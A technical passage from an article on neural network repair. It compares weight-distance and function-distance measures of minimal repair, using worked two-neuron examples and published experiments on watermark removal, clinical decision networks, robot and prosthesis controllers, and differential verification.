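But the first neuron is on for every input, so this repair raises the output by 1 everywhere. The second neuron is off up to x = 9, so changing its weight leaves the output unchanged over nine-tenths of the input range. Averaged over inputs from 0 to 10, the smaller weight change raises the output by 1 and the larger one raises it by 0.05.

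Dividing the first neuron's incoming weight and bias by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 100 does not change the function the network computes. The neuron's value becomes 0.1 and its outgoing weight becomes 100, so their product is still 10. But raising the output by 1 through this neuron now requires increasing its outgoing weight by 10, from 100 to 110, while doing so through the second neuron still requires a change of only 1. The minimal L1 repair now uses the second neuron and leaves the outputs for all inputs up to 9 unchanged.

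The other distances behave similarly, although they spread the change over both weights:

| Distance minimised | Size, original weights | Rise for inputs up to 9 | Size, rescaled weights | Rise for inputs up to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L2 | 0.0995 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.0099 |
| L∞ | 0.0909 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.0909 |

Weight distance therefore depends on which weights are used to represent a function. The minimal L1 repair changes a different weight once the divisor passes 10, because the first hidden value then drops below the second. More generally, rescaling can make any neuron that is on for the repaired input the most active one. So for each such neuron, some rescaled version of the network has a minimal L1 repair that changes that neuron's outgoing weight.

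### The same function with different weights

Rescaling works because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for every positive α. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the rescaling for a hidden neuron in any layer, which multiplies the neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and divides its outgoing weights by α. Each neuron can have its own α, so a network with 150 hidden neurons has a 150-dimensional family of exact equivalents.

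Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this symmetry in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to challenge the hypothesis that trained networks work on new data because they sit in flat minima, where moving the weights a little hardly changes the training error. Rescaling can turn a given network into one that computes the same function but sits in an arbitrarily sharp minimum, so most measures of flatness can't explain good performance on their own. They remark that the mapping from inputs to outputs matters, not the parameters themselves. The same reasoning applies to weight distance.

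The size of a minimal repair is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the weights. A vendor who wants a watermark to look resilient could divide all the weights and biases entering the last hidden layer by 100 and multiply all the weights leaving it by 100. Every minimal change to the last layer would then be 100 times as large, although the network would be no harder to tamper with. This uniform rescaling keeps the watermarks in the same order when ranked by minimal change, but rescaling neurons by different amounts can change the order.

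Comparing the sizes of changes in different layers is also unreliable, because rescaling the weights can reverse which layer needs the smaller change. In the running example, the smallest L∞ change that produces a tie on ⟨3, 4⟩ is 1 for the last layer and 2/7 for the hidden layer. Multiplying the hidden layer's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes these values to 0.1 for the last layer and 20/7 for the hidden layer.

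*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the other weight changes that do not change a network's function. One is swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with all their weights. In the running example, this moves the weights an L1 distance of 12 without changing any output, whereas a last-layer repair of ⟨3, 4⟩ needs a distance of only 2. Networks with tanh activations allow sign flips instead of rescaling. In a Transformer's attention layers, one can multiply the query weights by any invertible matrix and undo the effect in the key weights. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) concludes from scaling and swapping that comparing parameters directly does not reliably show how similar two networks are.

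*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) proposes a distance between networks that rescaling doesn't affect. A path runs from an input or a bias through the network to an output, and its value is the product of the weights and any bias along it. Rescaling a neuron on the path multiplies one factor by α and divides the next by α, so the product stays the same. The distance between two networks is the sum of the absolute differences between their path values. If no weight changes sign between the networks, the absolute differences between their outputs on an input x sum to at most this distance times the larger of 1 and the largest coordinate of x in absolute value.

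In the two-neuron example, this distance gives the same answer for both versions of the network, but it ranks the wrong repair as smaller. Changing the first neuron's outgoing weight changes one path by 1, so the distance is 1. Changing the second neuron's outgoing weight changes the path from the input by 1 and the path from the bias by 9, so the distance is 10. These two path changes cancel at x = 9 and nearly cancel just above it, but the distance adds their sizes. The repair that alters every output therefore counts as the smaller one. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) argues more generally that rescaling is only one source of ambiguity, and that a measure can be unaffected by rescaling and still be ill-posed.

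### How a repair at one input reaches another

For the last layer, one can calculate the side effects exactly. Let v be the last hidden values for the input x that needs repair, and let d be the change that its scores need. With a single input, the pseudoinverse formula of Evans and Tanner gives the smallest L2 change to the weights as

Δ = d·vᵀ / (v·v),

where vᵀ is v written as a row and v·v is the sum of the squared hidden values. Another input x′, with hidden values v′, then has its scores changed by

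Δ·v′ = d · (v·v′) / (v·v).

The output for the other input changes by the same correction multiplied by a factor of (v·v′)/(v·v). This factor is 0 if no hidden neuron is on for both inputs and 1 if the hidden values are identical. It equals the cosine of the angle between v and v′ times the length of v′ divided by the length of v, so it can exceed 1 when v′ is longer than v.

In the running example, ⟨3, 4⟩ has hidden values ⟨0, 2⟩ and ⟨4, 3⟩ has ⟨0, 5⟩, so the share is 10/4 = 2.5. A repair that raises the margin at ⟨3, 4⟩ by 4 raises it at ⟨4, 3⟩ by 10, so the side effect is larger than the intended effect. The input ⟨−3, −4⟩ has hidden values ⟨5, 0⟩ and a share of 0, so its scores don't change.

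Hidden values after a ReLU are never negative, so an input's share of the correction is never negative either. When a repair makes one label gain on another at x, the same label therefore gains on the other at every other input, or the gap stays the same. If an input is correctly given the losing label, that label stays ahead of the gaining one only if its lead is larger than the input's share of the correction.

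The other two distances have shares of their own, which follow from the one-input repairs described earlier:

| Weight distance | Share of the correction that reaches x′ |
|---|---|
| L2 | v·v′ divided by v·v |
| L∞ | sum of v′ over the neurons that are on for x, divided by the sum of v |
| L1 | v′ⱼ divided by vⱼ, where j is the most active neuron on x |

(The L∞ entry assumes that the weights from neurons that are off for x stay where they are. The L∞ distance doesn't require this, so a solver can add further side effects at no cost.)

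The L∞ share depends on the network's overall activity, which may be similar for most inputs. The L1 share depends on a single neuron, so the L1 repair affects every input that neuron responds to, which could be many inputs or very few besides x.

With several listed inputs, L2 repair applies a weighted sum of their corrections to an input with hidden values v′. The coefficients are those that best reconstruct v′ from the listed hidden values by least squares. Listing an input with a required change of zero therefore also protects other inputs with similar hidden values.

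### Removing watermarks from a digit recogniser

Goldberger and colleagues ran the earliest test of how minimal repairs affect a network's behaviour on other inputs. Their digit recogniser has 784 inputs, 150 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, and it gives prescribed labels to 100 watermark images. They computed the smallest changes to the last layer's weights that would change the labels of one or more watermarks, then measured the modified network's accuracy on ordinary digits. When changing more than one watermark's label, they sampled many sets of each size.

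| Watermarks altered | Weight distance | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 97% | | |
| 1 | L∞ | 87% | 86% | 88% |
| 1 | L1 | 94% | 56% | 97% |
| 5 | L∞ | 59% | 47% | 80% |
| 5 | L1 | 86% | 51% | 97% |
| 25 | L∞ | 9.5% | 0.3% | 41% |
| 100 | L∞ | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Changing the label of one strange image, by the smallest possible amount, cost the network ten percentage points of accuracy on ordinary digits in L∞. The results for small sets of watermarks suggest where those points went:

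| Watermarks altered, L∞ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 87% | 79% | 71% | 64% | 59% | 53% | 48% |
| 97% reduced by a tenth each time | 87% | 79% | 71% | 64% | 57% | 52% | 46% |
| Lowest accuracy | 86% | 76% | 66% | 57% | 47% | 38% | 28% |

This is the pattern one would expect if altering a watermark stopped the network from recognising the digit that the watermark is labelled with. Each additional watermark would then reduce the remaining accuracy by a tenth on average, because there are ten digits and some watermarks share a label with an earlier one. In the worst sets, every watermark has a different label, and accuracy falls by nine or ten points each time. In the best sets, they all share a label, which would explain why the highest accuracy is still 88% for sets of two, three or four.

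The L∞ share offers a possible explanation. If total activity is similar across images, lowering one label's score on the watermark lowers it by a similar amount on every image. Genuine fives then stop being classified as fives, along with the watermark. This explanation is an inference, because Goldberger and colleagues report only overall accuracy, not accuracy for each digit, but it fits the first four averages to the nearest percentage point.

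Accuracy after altering all 100 watermarks was 5%, below the 10% of random guessing. For one set of 25, it was 0.3%. A network that is wrong this consistently can still tell the digits apart, but its changed weights lower the right label's score almost every time.

For a single watermark, L1 repairs did less damage than L∞ repairs on average but much more in the worst case, as the L1 share predicts. The average L1 change was about 28, mostly in a single weight, while the average L∞ repair moved no weight by more than 0.34. The L1 repairs were therefore some 80 times as large when measured by the largest single change, but smaller when measured by L1 distance, and they preserved more accuracy on average. Whether these results support the hypothesis that smaller repairs do less damage depends on the choice of distance.

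In one run, an L1 repair aimed at five watermarks changed the labels of 80, without significantly reducing accuracy on digits. The watermarks evidently share hidden neurons that ordinary digits use much less. Accuracy is also a limited measure of side effects, since it barely changed despite 75 unintended label changes.

A thief who wants to alter this network's watermarks would choose a larger weight change that preserves accuracy over a smaller one that destroys it. Goldberger and colleagues concluded that the 100 watermarks were enough to protect the network because the smallest L∞ change that alters all of them makes it useless. That result doesn't rule out a larger change that keeps the network accurate, and the run that altered 80 watermarks comes close to being one.

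### Equal distances, different damage

A more recent experiment holds the weight distance fixed and varies where the changes go. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained small networks to decide whether a radiotherapy request can go to automated planning or needs a physicist. They planted a flaw in each of 18 networks with 433 parameters. Then they gave the weights and the clinical rules to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and asked it to find and correct the flaw with the fewest weight changes. It repaired 16 networks, changing a median of three parameters. Fourteen of these repairs broke no correct decisions on about 420,000 test requests.

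For each repair, they also applied the same number of changes, of the same sizes, to randomly chosen parameters, so the random edit matched the repair in L0, L1, L2 and L∞ distance. The repaired networks were at least 99.995% accurate, while the randomly edited ones scored between 46% and 98%. This shows that none of the four distances can predict by itself how much of a network's behaviour survives. It doesn't compare two corrections of the same mistake, though, because most possible edits aren't repairs.

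Among the successful repairs, the largest changes were often the least harmful. Nine repairs built new detectors for a missing rule, some with weights of up to 20 million, and broke no correct decisions. Three others corrected a shifted threshold by adjusting one to three biases. Of these, one broke 2 correct decisions and another broke 18. In a set of pilot networks, eleven of the twelve neurons that Claude rebuilt had been on for fewer than 3% of requests. Like the second neuron in the example above, a neuron that is nearly always off can be changed a lot with little effect on behaviour.

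A tiny edit can also do harm. In one network with a hidden trigger, Claude misdiagnosed the flaw and changed a single parameter, which left the trigger in place and made 1,181 correct decisions wrong.

The evidence favours minimality more when changes are measured by the number of weights changed. Fine-tuning on 200,000 labelled requests repaired all 18 networks in both settings Nusrat and Nusrat tried, but it changed most of the 433 parameters. With a constant learning rate, it changed 378 to 431 parameters and broke a median of 32 correct decisions and at most 2,538. With the networks' own training schedule, it changed 432 or 433 and broke a median of 3 and at most 114, so the setting that changed more parameters broke fewer decisions. The two methods differ in more than the number of parameters changed, because fine-tuning used examples of the flaw, while Claude had only rules and weights.

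Limiting the size of the weights is useful for deployment, even if it does little to preserve behaviour. Every edit that introduced weights of 100,000 or more failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which can't represent numbers above 65,504. In all but one of these cases, the score became undefined and every request went to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist.

### What a small weight change does guarantee

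There is a mathematical defence of minimality. By the lower bound of Evans and Tanner, a weight change of L2 size s can alter the label of an input only if the input's margin is at most

√2 · L · s,

where L bounds how fast the scores for that input change with the weights. (For L1 distance the factor √2 becomes 1, and for L∞ it becomes 2, with L measured to match.) Every input with a larger margin keeps its label. A smaller repair lowers the threshold, so a minimal repair protects more inputs than any other repair, as far as this bound can tell.

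For the last layer, the bound leaves out the angle between v and v′. There L is the length of v′, and the minimal repair of a gap m has size m/(√2·‖v‖₂), so the bound allows the margin at x′ to move by m·‖v′‖₂/‖v‖₂. The true movement is this number times the cosine of the angle. The bound therefore gives the movement that would occur if the hidden values of any other input x′ pointed in the same direction as those of the repaired input.

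With all layers free to change, the bound is much looser. The figures for the pruned ResNet18, on the image with a margin of 2.55, show how much:

| Weights pruned | L2 weight change | Largest movement the bound allows | Actual movement of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | less than 0.01 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | less than 0.01 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.32 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | 5.38 |

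The bound could rule out a label change only up to 10% pruning, but the label first changed at 17%, when the bound was 72.9 compared with a margin of 2.55. Between 12% and 16%, the weights changed a lot and the margin fell by 1.32. One more percentage point of pruning then reduced it by another 4.06. This network is also an unfavourable case, because Evans and Tanner had trained it so that pruning would trigger a hidden misbehaviour. An ordinary network might tolerate more pruning, which would make the bound even looser.

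The guarantee therefore covers few inputs unless the repair is extremely small. With L at about 564, the guarantee for a repair of size 0.01 covers only inputs with a margin above 8, three times the margin of the image in the test.

The bound also only limits how far the function can move when the weights move a little. It does not guarantee that a small change in the weights can produce any given small change in the function. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation function?* (2019) studies this second property, called inverse stability, and finds that it can fail. A repair that hardly changes the function may therefore require weights far from the original ones, and a search for the smallest weight change would then miss it.

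### Measuring the function directly

Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, compared changes in weights with changes in behaviour in practice. They define the distance between two networks as the square root of the average squared difference between their outputs on inputs from the data. In the two-neuron example, with inputs spread evenly from 0 to 10, the distance between the original and repaired networks is 1 if the repair changes the first weight and about 0.18 if it changes the second.

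In one experiment, researchers trained an image classifier and measured how far its weights and its function moved. Early in training, a given movement of the weights changed the function more than it did later. For most of the training, passes through the data that moved the weights further tended to change the function less. Measured from the starting point, the two distances did grow together, though not at a constant rate.

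One of their findings favours minimal repair. Once the test error had levelled off, the ratio between the two distances settled near a constant value, and repair normally starts from a network at that stage. In the tests of 3M-DNN, the search that made the largest weight changes also left the least accurate networks. But the ratio may not hold during repair, because training steps average over many examples, while a repair targets a few inputs and can change whichever weights most affect the network's outputs on them.

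In the last layer, L2 weight distance would track the average squared change in the scores exactly only if all the hidden neurons had the same average squared value and the product of any two different neurons' values averaged zero. Because values after a ReLU are never negative, the second condition means that practically no input may switch on two neurons at once. Trained networks don't meet this condition. In the digit recogniser, many neurons were active together on a single image.

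Benjamin and colleagues found that a few hundred examples were generally enough to estimate the function distance to within a few per cent. The examples need no labels, because the calculation only compares the outputs of two networks.

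## Minimising the change in behaviour instead of the change in weights

A user who cares about a network's outputs can include them directly in the optimisation problem. The optimisation can keep the error low on sampled data, forbid changes on chosen inputs, or limit the largest change over a whole region.

The two-neuron network from the last section outputs 10 + ReLU(x − 9), and its output at x = 10 must rise from 11 to 12. Raising the first outgoing weight by 0.1 lifts every output by 1, while raising the second by 1 changes the output only for inputs above 9.

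### Keeping the loss low on sampled data

Majd and colleagues treat the specification as a hard constraint and minimise the training error. For the layer that may change, their program is

minimise Σₙ ‖yₙ − tₙ‖² + δ
subject to the specification on every sample it covers, and
no weight or bias in the layer changing by more than δ,

where yₙ is the new network's output on sample n and tₙ is the target from the training data. A target may conflict with the specification. The specification then wins, and the error on that sample stays above zero.

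If a hidden layer changes, minimising the squared errors is a mixed-integer quadratic program, because the big-M encoding uses 0-or-1 variables. If only the last layer changes, the outputs are linear in the weights and no 0-or-1 variables are needed. The squared errors are then a convex quadratic function of the weights, so the problem is an ordinary quadratic program.

For the two-neuron network, take the samples x = 0, 1, …, 10, with the original outputs as targets. If a and b are the changes to the first and second outgoing weights, the program becomes

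minimise 1000a² + (10a + b)² + δ
subject to 10a + b ≥ 1, |a| ≤ δ and |b| ≤ δ.

The solution is a = 0.005 and b = 0.95, which raises the outputs for inputs up to 9 by 0.05, compared with 0.909 for the minimal L∞ repair. Without δ in the objective, the solution would be a = 0 and b = 1, and those outputs would not change.

δ has less effect as the data grow, because the loss is summed over samples and δ is not. With a hundred samples up to 9, instead of ten, the rise would be 0.005. But δ still matters for weights that the samples don't constrain. If a neuron is off on every sample, its outgoing weights don't affect the loss, and only δ keeps them near their old values.

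Majd and colleagues tried the program on four networks:

| Network | Layer changed | Largest weight change |
|---|---|---|
| rotation of points in the plane | first hidden | 0.391 |
| | second hidden | 0.441 |
| | output | 0.761 |
| position of a robot arm | third hidden | 0.576 |
| | output | 0.802 |
| ACAS Xu, first group of faulty inputs | output | 0.000098 |
| ACAS Xu, second group | output | 0.00114 |
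| steering of a mobile robot | output | 2.45 |

For the rotation and robot-arm networks, changing a hidden layer gave lower errors and smaller weight changes than changing the output layer. The mobile robot had to avoid an obstacle that its training had not covered. Its repair needed by far the largest weight change, but the new controller slowed the robot near the obstacle and returned to its old behaviour farther away. In some cases, repairing the last layer was impossible. The experiments don't include minimal weight repairs of the same networks, so they don't show how much of the original behaviour the loss term preserved.

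A follow-up, *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, applied the method to the controller of a powered ankle prosthesis. The controller had three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Each repair used 150 samples, and the tests used 2,000 others. The results are averages over 50 runs:

| Requirement | Method | Time | Violations corrected | Safe samples made unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
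| limit on the ankle angle | repair | 233 s | 99% | 0.09% |
| | retraining | 127 s | 98% | 0.65% |
| | fine-tuning | 25 s | 97% | 0.95% |
| limit on the change per step | repair | 112 s | 98% | 0.19% |
| | retraining | 101 s | 98% | 0.28% |
| | fine-tuning | 8 s | 88% | 2.47% |
| forbidden combinations of joint angles | repair | 480 s | 93% | 0.11% |
| | retraining | 180 s | 76% | 0.12% |
| | fine-tuning | 18 s | 72% | 0.27% |

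The repair left some violations uncorrected because its guarantee covers only the samples in the program. Its advantage was clearest on the forbidden combinations, a requirement that contains an "or". It broke few safe samples, but on two of the three requirements retraining also broke few, and the figures varied too much between runs to show which method was better on those two.

Repair time rises quickly with the size of the layer. For the 64-neuron layer mentioned earlier, where a full repair took six hours, one 30-minute repair of 10 neurons reached an objective of 42.99, close to the full repair's 40.29. But the researchers chose those neurons by solving the full problem with an L1 penalty, so the shortcut depended on the slow computation it was meant to replace. With 256 neurons per layer and 1,000 samples, they stopped the solver after 10 hours and kept its best repair, which corrected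 every violation in the test but may not have been optimal.

### Forbidding changes on chosen inputs

A program can instead require that certain outputs stay exactly as they are. This needs no labels, because the original network supplies the outputs to preserve.

Suppose a network has one output, its last hidden values on a faulty input are ⟨4, 2, 1⟩, and the output there must rise by at least 4. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the changes to the last layer's weights, the repair must satisfy

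4d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃ ≥ 4.

Preserving an input with hidden values ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ adds the equation d₁ = 0, and other inputs add equations in the same way. The minimum rises with each one:

| Hidden values of the preserved inputs | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ | 2 | 1.79 | 1.33 |
| ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ and ⟨0, 1, 0⟩ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ⟨1, 0, 0⟩, ⟨0, 1, 0⟩ and ⟨0, 0, 1⟩ | no repair | no repair | no repair |

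For L2 distance, the minimum is the required rise divided by the length of the component of the faulty input's hidden values perpendicular to those of every preserved input. Preserving inputs that resemble the faulty one therefore increases the minimum the most. Preserving one input with hidden values ⟨4, 2, 0⟩ raises all three minimums to 4.

No repair exists when the faulty input's hidden values are a weighted sum of the preserved inputs' hidden values. The digit recogniser of Goldberger and colleagues has 150 hidden neurons, so preserving all the scores on 150 images with linearly independent hidden values would rule out any change to the last layer's weights.

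Allowing a tolerance makes repair possible again. If each of the three preserved outputs in the table may move by up to 0.6, there is a repair with an L1 distance of 1.6. For a classifier, preserving the label is usually enough, which requires only that the margin stay positive.

If a repair changes only the last layer, preserving the outputs for a list of inputs exactly also preserves the output for any other input whose hidden values are a weighted sum of theirs. In the two-neuron network, all inputs up to 9 have hidden values ⟨10, 0⟩, so preserving the output for one of them preserves it for all of them and forces the repair to use the second neuron. There is no such simple rule if the repair changes a hidden layer.

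Preserving every output in a region is harder in general. Wurm studies this problem in the context of watermarking, asking whether a network of limited size can match the original throughout a region but change its answer on at least one secret input outside it. If the new weights have a limited number of digits, the problem is in Σ₂ᴾ, and Wurm conjectures that it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

### Minimising the largest change

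Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li's *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* measures a repair by the largest difference between the old and new outputs over all permitted inputs. Their tool, REASSURE, keeps the original weights and adds the output of a small patch network to the original output. This changes the architecture, so it isn't a repair in the strict sense.

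REASSURE first finds the linear region A around a faulty input, where the activation pattern stays the same and the network f is a linear function. It then looks for a correction cx + d that solves

minimise H
subject to |cx + d| ≤ H and f(x) + cx + d meeting the specification, for every x in A.

Linear programming duality, which PROF also uses, turns these infinitely many conditions into a finite linear program.

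One of the paper's examples is f = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), with inputs between 0 and 1 and an output that must lie between 0 and 2. The only faulty region is where both neurons are on. There f equals 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which ranges from 0 at ⟨0.2, 0.4⟩ to 3 at ⟨1, 1⟩. Every repair must lower the output at ⟨1, 1⟩ by at least 1. Subtracting a third of f in this region is enough, and changes no output by more than 1, so it is minimal. (The patch printed in the paper, −x₁/2 − x₂/2, also has a largest change of 1, but it produces −0.3 at ⟨0.2, 0.4⟩, which breaks the specification.)

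A second part of the patch confines the correction to A. It computes a value g that equals 1 on A and falls to 0 across a narrow border, whose width a parameter γ controls. With p for the correction and K for a number at least as large as |p| anywhere, the full patch is

ReLU(p + K·g − K) − ReLU(−p + K·g − K).

On A, where g = 1, this equals p. Where g = 0, neither ReLU is on and the patch has no effect.

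Fu and Li prove three things about a patch for one region, provided γ is large enough:

- It repairs the whole linear region.
- It leaves the output unchanged on every linear region that doesn't touch the repaired one, and a neighbouring region that met the specification still meets it.
- No network that is linear on the repaired region and meets the specification there has a smaller largest change.

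They leave open how large γ has to be, and the third result doesn't cover networks that bend inside the region.

The repair stays local because of g, since minimising the largest change doesn't by itself keep it local. In the two-neuron network, both repairs have a largest change of 1, but one affects the whole input range and the other only a tenth of it.

REASSURE runs in time polynomial in the size of the network and the number of faulty linear regions, but a specification can cover exponentially many regions. The hardness results for region repair do not apply to it because it is allowed to add neurons. On a collision-avoidance network with about 3,000 parameters, each patch added 66 parameters on average, so patching all 87 faulty regions added roughly 5,700. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%.

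Fu and Li also removed the 100 watermarks from Goldberger and colleagues' digit recogniser. Its accuracy stayed at 96.8%, compared with 5.1% after the minimal L∞ repair of the last layer. A thief who knows the secret images and can add neurons can therefore erase these watermarks while keeping the network accurate.

The patches correct few errors beyond the reported ones. In another digit recogniser with 98.0% accuracy, patching 10, 20, 50 and 100 misclassified test images raised accuracy to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%. The test set has 10,000 images, so the patched images account for the whole gain.

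REASSURE did badly at enforcing the prosthesis's limit on the change per step, where it corrected 19% of the violations and made 85% of the safe samples unsafe. The test went beyond what the tool was designed for, because that limit depends on the previous ankle angle, which is one of the inputs, while REASSURE's specifications set fixed limits on the outputs.

### Measuring the difference between two networks

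Checking how far a repair has changed a network over a region is a verification problem. The user feeds the same input to both networks, subtracts their outputs, and uses a verifier to check whether the difference can reach a given ε. A binary search over ε then finds the largest difference. If one of the networks always outputs 0, the difference is simply the other's output, so ordinary verification is a special case of this task.

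*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) defines two networks as ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than ε throughout a region. Deciding whether two networks are ε-equivalent is co-NP-complete, and the paper proves that deciding whether they always give the same label is too.

Bounding the two networks separately gives loose results. In the two-neuron example, the original output lies between 10 and 11, and the output after raising the second weight lies between 10 and 12. These ranges alone allow a difference of 2, although the true maximum is 1. Differential verification instead tracks the difference from layer to layer. If D is the difference between the values entering a layer, W and W′ are the old and new weights, and v′ holds the new network's values, the difference between the weighted sums is

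W·D + (W − W′)·v′,

plus any difference in the biases. In the example, D is 0 at the last layer and only one weight differs, so the bound is exactly 1. A repair of one layer suits this method well, because D stays at 0 until the computation reaches that layer.

VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues built, had a median speed-up of more than 10 times for ε-equivalence in eight of nine comparisons with other tools. On pruned networks for particle physics, it was more than 300 times as fast as α,β-CROWN.

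A small difference in scores can still change a label if the margin is small. Requiring the same label everywhere is usually too strict, since almost any change to a network moves some decision boundary, and tracking differences didn't speed up that check. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the original network's confidence is at least some threshold c. At that confidence, the top score leads every other by at least

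ln(c / (1 − c)),

which is about 2.2 for c = 90%. If a verifier proves that a repair moves no score by more than 1, no lead can shrink by more than 2, so every input in the region with at least 90% confidence keeps its label.

### Costs, data and guarantees

The goals differ most in the data they need and in what they guarantee about inputs that nobody listed:

| Goal | Solver | Data beyond the specification | Guarantee on unlisted inputs |
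|---|---|---|---|
| smallest weight change | linear program for the last layer; verifier or mixed-integer linear program for a hidden layer | none | labels stay where the margin exceeds a bound |
| lowest loss | quadratic program for the last layer; mixed-integer quadratic program for a hidden layer | samples with targets | none from the loss |
| chosen outputs unchanged | as for the smallest weight change | samples without labels | for the last layer, weighted sums of preserved hidden values |
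| smallest largest change, with a patch | one linear program per faulty linear region | none | faulty regions repaired, outputs away from them unchanged |

Users can combine several of these goals. A quadratic program for the last layer can minimise the loss while keeping the outputs on chosen inputs exactly the same and capping the weight change. A verifier can then bound the largest difference between the repaired network's outputs and the original's.

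Recent methods also combine the two objectives. PROF, by Ma and colleagues, first uses gradient descent on the earlier layers to make the hidden values of similar people more alike while keeping the error low on a small set of training data. It then minimises the weight change in the last layer. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) drops the hard specification. It requires a violation score below a threshold and limits the loss of accuracy to a stated amount, both measured on data, so a successful repair may leave some violations.

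For controllers, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* uses a method closer to REASSURE's. Its tool, ReachECO, lays small patches over the original controller and changes its decisions only in regions that the safety analysis reaches. Each patch affects few inputs, but a controller that was unsafe to begin with may need many.
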